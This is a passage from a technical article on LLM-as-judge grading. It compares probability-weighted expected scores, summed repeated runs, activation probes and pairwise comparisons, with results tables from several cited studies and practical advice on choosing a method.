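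A developer who has access to the probabilities needs only one call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, including the easily forgotten step of dividing each score's probability by the total for all permitted scores. If 15% of A's probability fell on tokens that aren't scores and the developer skipped this step, A would get 0.85 × 4.2 = 3.57 instead of 4.2 and drop below B.

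*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes expected scores from GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 100, so a 60% chance of a 30 and a 40% chance of a 40 give a score of 34. Longer scales need more care because some models write 85 as two tokens, and software often reports only the 20 most likely tokens. A developer should check how much of the total probability the reported scores cover.

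### Where the mean beats the most likely score

Wang and colleagues, whose experiments with GPT-4o and three smaller judges came up earlier, compared the mean with the most likely score on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean picked the preferred response more often in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test category. When the judge scored each response separately, the RewardBench results, as percentages, were:

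| Judge | Explanation first: most likely | Explanation first: mean | Score only: most likely | Score only: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 72% of those. A tie counts as half right, so this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

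Lengthening the scale did not by itself reduce ties or raise accuracy. When the scale ran from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20%), and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. Rounding the mean to a whole number on the longer scale produced ties on only 3% of pairs and an accuracy of 86.5%, so a developer who has to report whole numbers can still avoid most ties.

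The table also shows that the mean helps less after an explanation. Suppose a response leaves out a detail, and half of the explanations the judge might write mention the omission. Those explanations lead to a 3, and the others lead to a 5. A judge that scores without explaining might spread its probability over both scores. Once it has written that a detail is missing, a 5 would contradict its explanation, so almost all the probability moves to the 3 and the mean is nearly the same as the most likely score.

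Dropping the explanation raised the four judges' accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean score and 1.4 points with the most likely score. These gains aren't a good reason to turn off reasoning in a current model, because the explanations were brief and GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points with the mean score.

The mean also discards the spread of the scores. A response with all its probability on 4 and one with its probability split evenly between 3 and 5 both average 4, though the second is riskier. Wang and colleagues tested a cautious version that subtracts from the mean a measure of how far scores fall below it, which would give these two responses 4 and about 3.3. For GPT-4o and Llama without explanations, this changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.6 points, so the plain mean seems good enough.

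### What the information-loss theorem proves

*TrustJudge* gives a theorem in support of expected scores. It states that two score distributions can have the same most likely score but different entropies and different means.

The proof only has to construct one such pair. Choose two scores, m and a, and give m a probability of 1 − ε and a a probability of ε, where ε is less than one half. The most likely score is m whatever the value of ε. The mean is

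m + ε(a − m),

so two different values of ε always produce two different means. The entropies differ too, because entropy rises steadily as ε goes from 0 to one half. With m = 4 and a = 5, values of 0.1 and 0.4 for ε give means of 4.1 and 4.4 and entropies of 0.47 and 0.97 bits.

The theorem is correct but narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only some pairs of distributions. The mean can be the same for two distributions that the most likely score separates. For example, a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 2 gives a mean of 3.4, as does a 40% chance of a 4 and a 60% chance of a 3, but the most likely scores are 4 and 3, respectively.

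The theorem also has nothing to do with accuracy. If a judge gives a 5 more probability because a response is long or flattering, the mean contains the same mistake, with more decimal places. In a possible example from *G-EVAL*, GPT-4's weighted scores were higher on average for summaries by GPT-3.5 than for summaries by freelance writers, even in the group where human judges had preferred the writers' summaries. Those judges agreed poorly with one another, so they may have been wrong, but the finer scores did not remove GPT-4's preference.

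*TrustJudge* shows the same gap between consistency and accuracy. The conflict ratio is how often a judge's separate scores for two responses disagree with its pairwise verdict on them. The full method combines expected scores with a 100-point scale. The last column shows how often the full method's score was closer than the ordinary score to a human-checked reference on a five-point scale, where 50% would mean no improvement.

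| Judge | Conflicts: ordinary scores | Conflicts: G-Eval-style scores | Conflicts: *TrustJudge* | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 50.3% |

Conflicts fell a good deal, mostly because of the probability weighting that G-Eval already used, but GPT-4o's scores were barely closer to the reference. On a 100-point scale, the last column is somewhat better, at 52% to 56%. The conflict ratio also counts tied scores as a conflict if the pairwise verdict has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would lower the ratio without adding information about quality.

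Finer scores may still produce better training data. The researchers trained two small models on preference pairs chosen with each kind of score. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of assistant answers, the Llama model's win rate was 24.2% with the finer scores and 20.9% with the coarser ones, and the Qwen model's was 18.8% and 15.1%. After a correction for response length, the gains shrank from 3.2 and 3.7 points to 1.4 and 1.7, so the finer scores apparently passed on some preference for longer answers.

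### Adding up several runs

A judge that reasons before scoring needs a different remedy, since its probabilities reflect only the reasoning it happened to write. DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria and a new analysis on every run, and Liu and colleagues add up the scores that a response receives over k runs:

total = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ.

They call this voting. They also shuffle the responses before each run, so a preference for one position tends to cancel out. With eight runs on a scale from 1 to 10, totals can go from 8 to 80, which gives 73 possible values instead of ten. Average accuracy over four sets of benchmark results was:

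| Runs | All runs added up | Better half added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (temperature 0) | 69.9% | |
| 1 (temperature 0.5) | 67.9% | |
| 8 (temperature 0.5) | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 (temperature 0.5) | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The published gains of 2.7 points for eight runs and 3.1 for 32 are measured against a single run at a temperature of 0.5. A developer using only one run would set the temperature to 0, and the gains over that baseline are 0.7 and 1.1 points. Quadrupling the runs from eight to 32 adds 0.4 points.

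For the last column, Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a run had picked the right response, and counted only the highest-rated half of the runs towards the total. Filtering improved the results more than adding runs did, since eight filtered runs beat 32 unfiltered ones.

Adding up runs makes the scale finer and also reduces random error. The two effects are easy to confuse, but a developer can get either one alone. Taking the most common score over many runs removes nearly all the noise, yet A and B from the start of this section would both still get a 4. Asking for one score from 0 to 100 gives a finer scale with all the noise of a single run. A sum does both. If the judge's scores for A and B follow the probabilities given there, and runs are independent, the chances are:

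| Runs per response | A higher | Tie | B higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

DeepSeek's results suggest that avoiding bad runs helped at least as much as having a finer scale. When the filter kept only one of the 32 runs, the final scores were back on the ten-point scale, but accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 71.0% for adding up all 32, which gives 289 possible totals. However, the filter is itself a trained judge, so it adds information that plain voting lacks.

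Running the judge more times does not correct a mistake that it makes every time. On pairs of responses with verifiable answers, where guessing would give 50%, the judge's accuracy rose only from 59.5% with one sampled run to 60.4% with 32. Giving the judge the correct answer raised its accuracy to 91.6%.

### Reading a score from inside the model

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's scores for the same response vary between runs. Twelve open judges scored responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. For the most consistent judges, 70% to 80% of scores matched the most common score for that response, compared with 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

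Ties were frequent too. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred, and the study reports how often judges agreed with that preference both with and without ties. The shares of ties and reversals follow from those figures:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
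| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

When ties are decided by a coin flip, the longer scale raises Llama's accuracy from 71% to 75%. It halves the number of ties for InternLM but leaves its accuracy at 51%, because InternLM was right on about half of the pairs it newly separated.

Girrbach and colleagues then tried three ways of getting a score without sampling any text:

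- The expected score on a scale from 1 to 10, when the judge must answer with a number only.
- The probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good.
- A probe that reads the model's internal activity at the point where it would write the score, trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

All three give decimals, and they return the same score for the same input. The next table shows average accuracy on ten sets of response pairs, with ordinary scores from 1 to 10 for comparison and random choices where those tied:

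| Judge | Ordinary score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

Expected scores worked best for the two largest judges but badly for Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities at the score position poorly reflected quality. When Qwen ranked 22 models' answers to the same prompt, its expected scores had a correlation of −0.15 with GPT-5 Mini's ranking, compared with 0.40 for its ordinary scores. Prometheus didn't follow the new prompts at all. The probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1, so it often worked like a yes-or-no verdict.

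Probes helped both judges that had trouble with expected scores, which fits the earlier finding that a judge's internal activity can predict expert ratings of summaries better than its written scores do. Probes need training data but may not need labels, since those trained to tell a strong model's answers from a weak model's did about as well on these pairs as those trained on GPT-4's preferences. However, probes trained without labels might learn to recognise the strong model's style instead of quality, and results varied considerably between training runs.

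Expected scores improved on ordinary scores when the task was to rank responses. On sets where people or GPT-4 had rated single responses, expected scores correlated with the ratings about as well as ordinary scores did (0.60 and 0.61 for Llama, 0.64 and 0.63 for Selene). The reference ratings used five-point scales, which favours ordinary scores. Still, a developer who wants to know how good a response is, rather than which of two is better, has little reason to think expected scores will help much.

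### Comparing responses directly

Pairwise grading recovers distinctions by showing the judge both responses. GPT-5 could order most of the pairs that its separate scores had tied. Using expected scores reduces this advantage. For GPT-4o on RewardBench without explanations, pairwise verdicts beat separate scores by 5.7 points when Wang and colleagues used the most likely answer in both formats, and by 2.5 points when they used the mean.

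The extra accuracy requires many more calls as the number of candidates grows. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 calls for four responses and 240 for 16, while ranking the whole list takes one. GPT-4o's rankings of six MT-Bench answers ordered about 86% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% for expected scores computed separately for each answer, but this format had the most position bias of the list formats tested.

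For pairs, the usual protection against position bias is to swap the order and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict. That brings back the ties the developer was trying to avoid. With probabilities, the developer can add the two runs together first:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

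The verdicts conflict, but A clearly has more support overall. For Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% when the prompt allowed ties. Position bias can still decide the result if it is much stronger in one direction than the other.

Pairwise verdicts can also be inconsistent. The judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. *TrustJudge* found contradictions in 11.7% of GPT-4o's sets of four responses, and adding the probabilities from both orders reduced this to 2.8%. The count includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. These aren't always errors, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Separate scores can't produce a cycle of preferences, because they place every response on the same scale.

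The biggest drawback of pairwise grading is that it has no absolute standard. The winner of a comparison may be useless, and if two assistants improve equally, their win rate against each other stays at 50%. An expected score of 4.2 can be compared with a pass mark or last month's average, although no level description covers the extra 0.2.

### Choosing a method

The practical differences show up in a typical task, choosing the best of four responses:

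| Method | Calls | What it needs | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 4 | Token probabilities | Yes |
| Eight runs added up | 32, or 8 if the judge scores all four together | Runs that differ | Yes |
| Probe | 4 | Access to the model's internals, and training pairs | Only after fitting to graded responses |
| Pairwise, both orders | 12 | Nothing extra, though probabilities help | No |

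The expected score is the sensible default when the judge answers without long reasoning and its probabilities are available, because it takes no more compute than an ordinary score. Qwen3 14B's failure is a reason to test the expected score on a graded sample first.

Repeated runs are better when the judge reasons at length, when the provider hides the probabilities, or when the result must still be interpretable on the rubric's scale. They waste money if every run gives nearly the same result. Shuffling the levels between runs helps prevent this. Based on DeepSeek's figures, eight runs are plenty for most purposes.

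A probe makes sense for a team that runs its own open model and grades very large numbers of similar responses. Pairwise grading is better when the judge is strong, the candidates are few and close in quality, and only the winner matters.

A developer can also combine methods, for example by using expected scores to pick the top three of 16 candidates and then comparing those three in pairs, in both orders. This would take 22 calls, while comparing all 16 the same way would take 240. None of these studies tested that combination, and it would fail if the best response did not score in the top three.

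Some ties should be kept. The difference between scores of 4.21 and 4.19, for example, is probably noise. *TrustJudge* therefore recommends a small tolerance, set by the developer, and counts two responses as tied if their scores differ by less than that. A reasonable way to choose the tolerance is to grade the same responses twice, with the prompt slightly reworded the second time, and measure how much the scores change.
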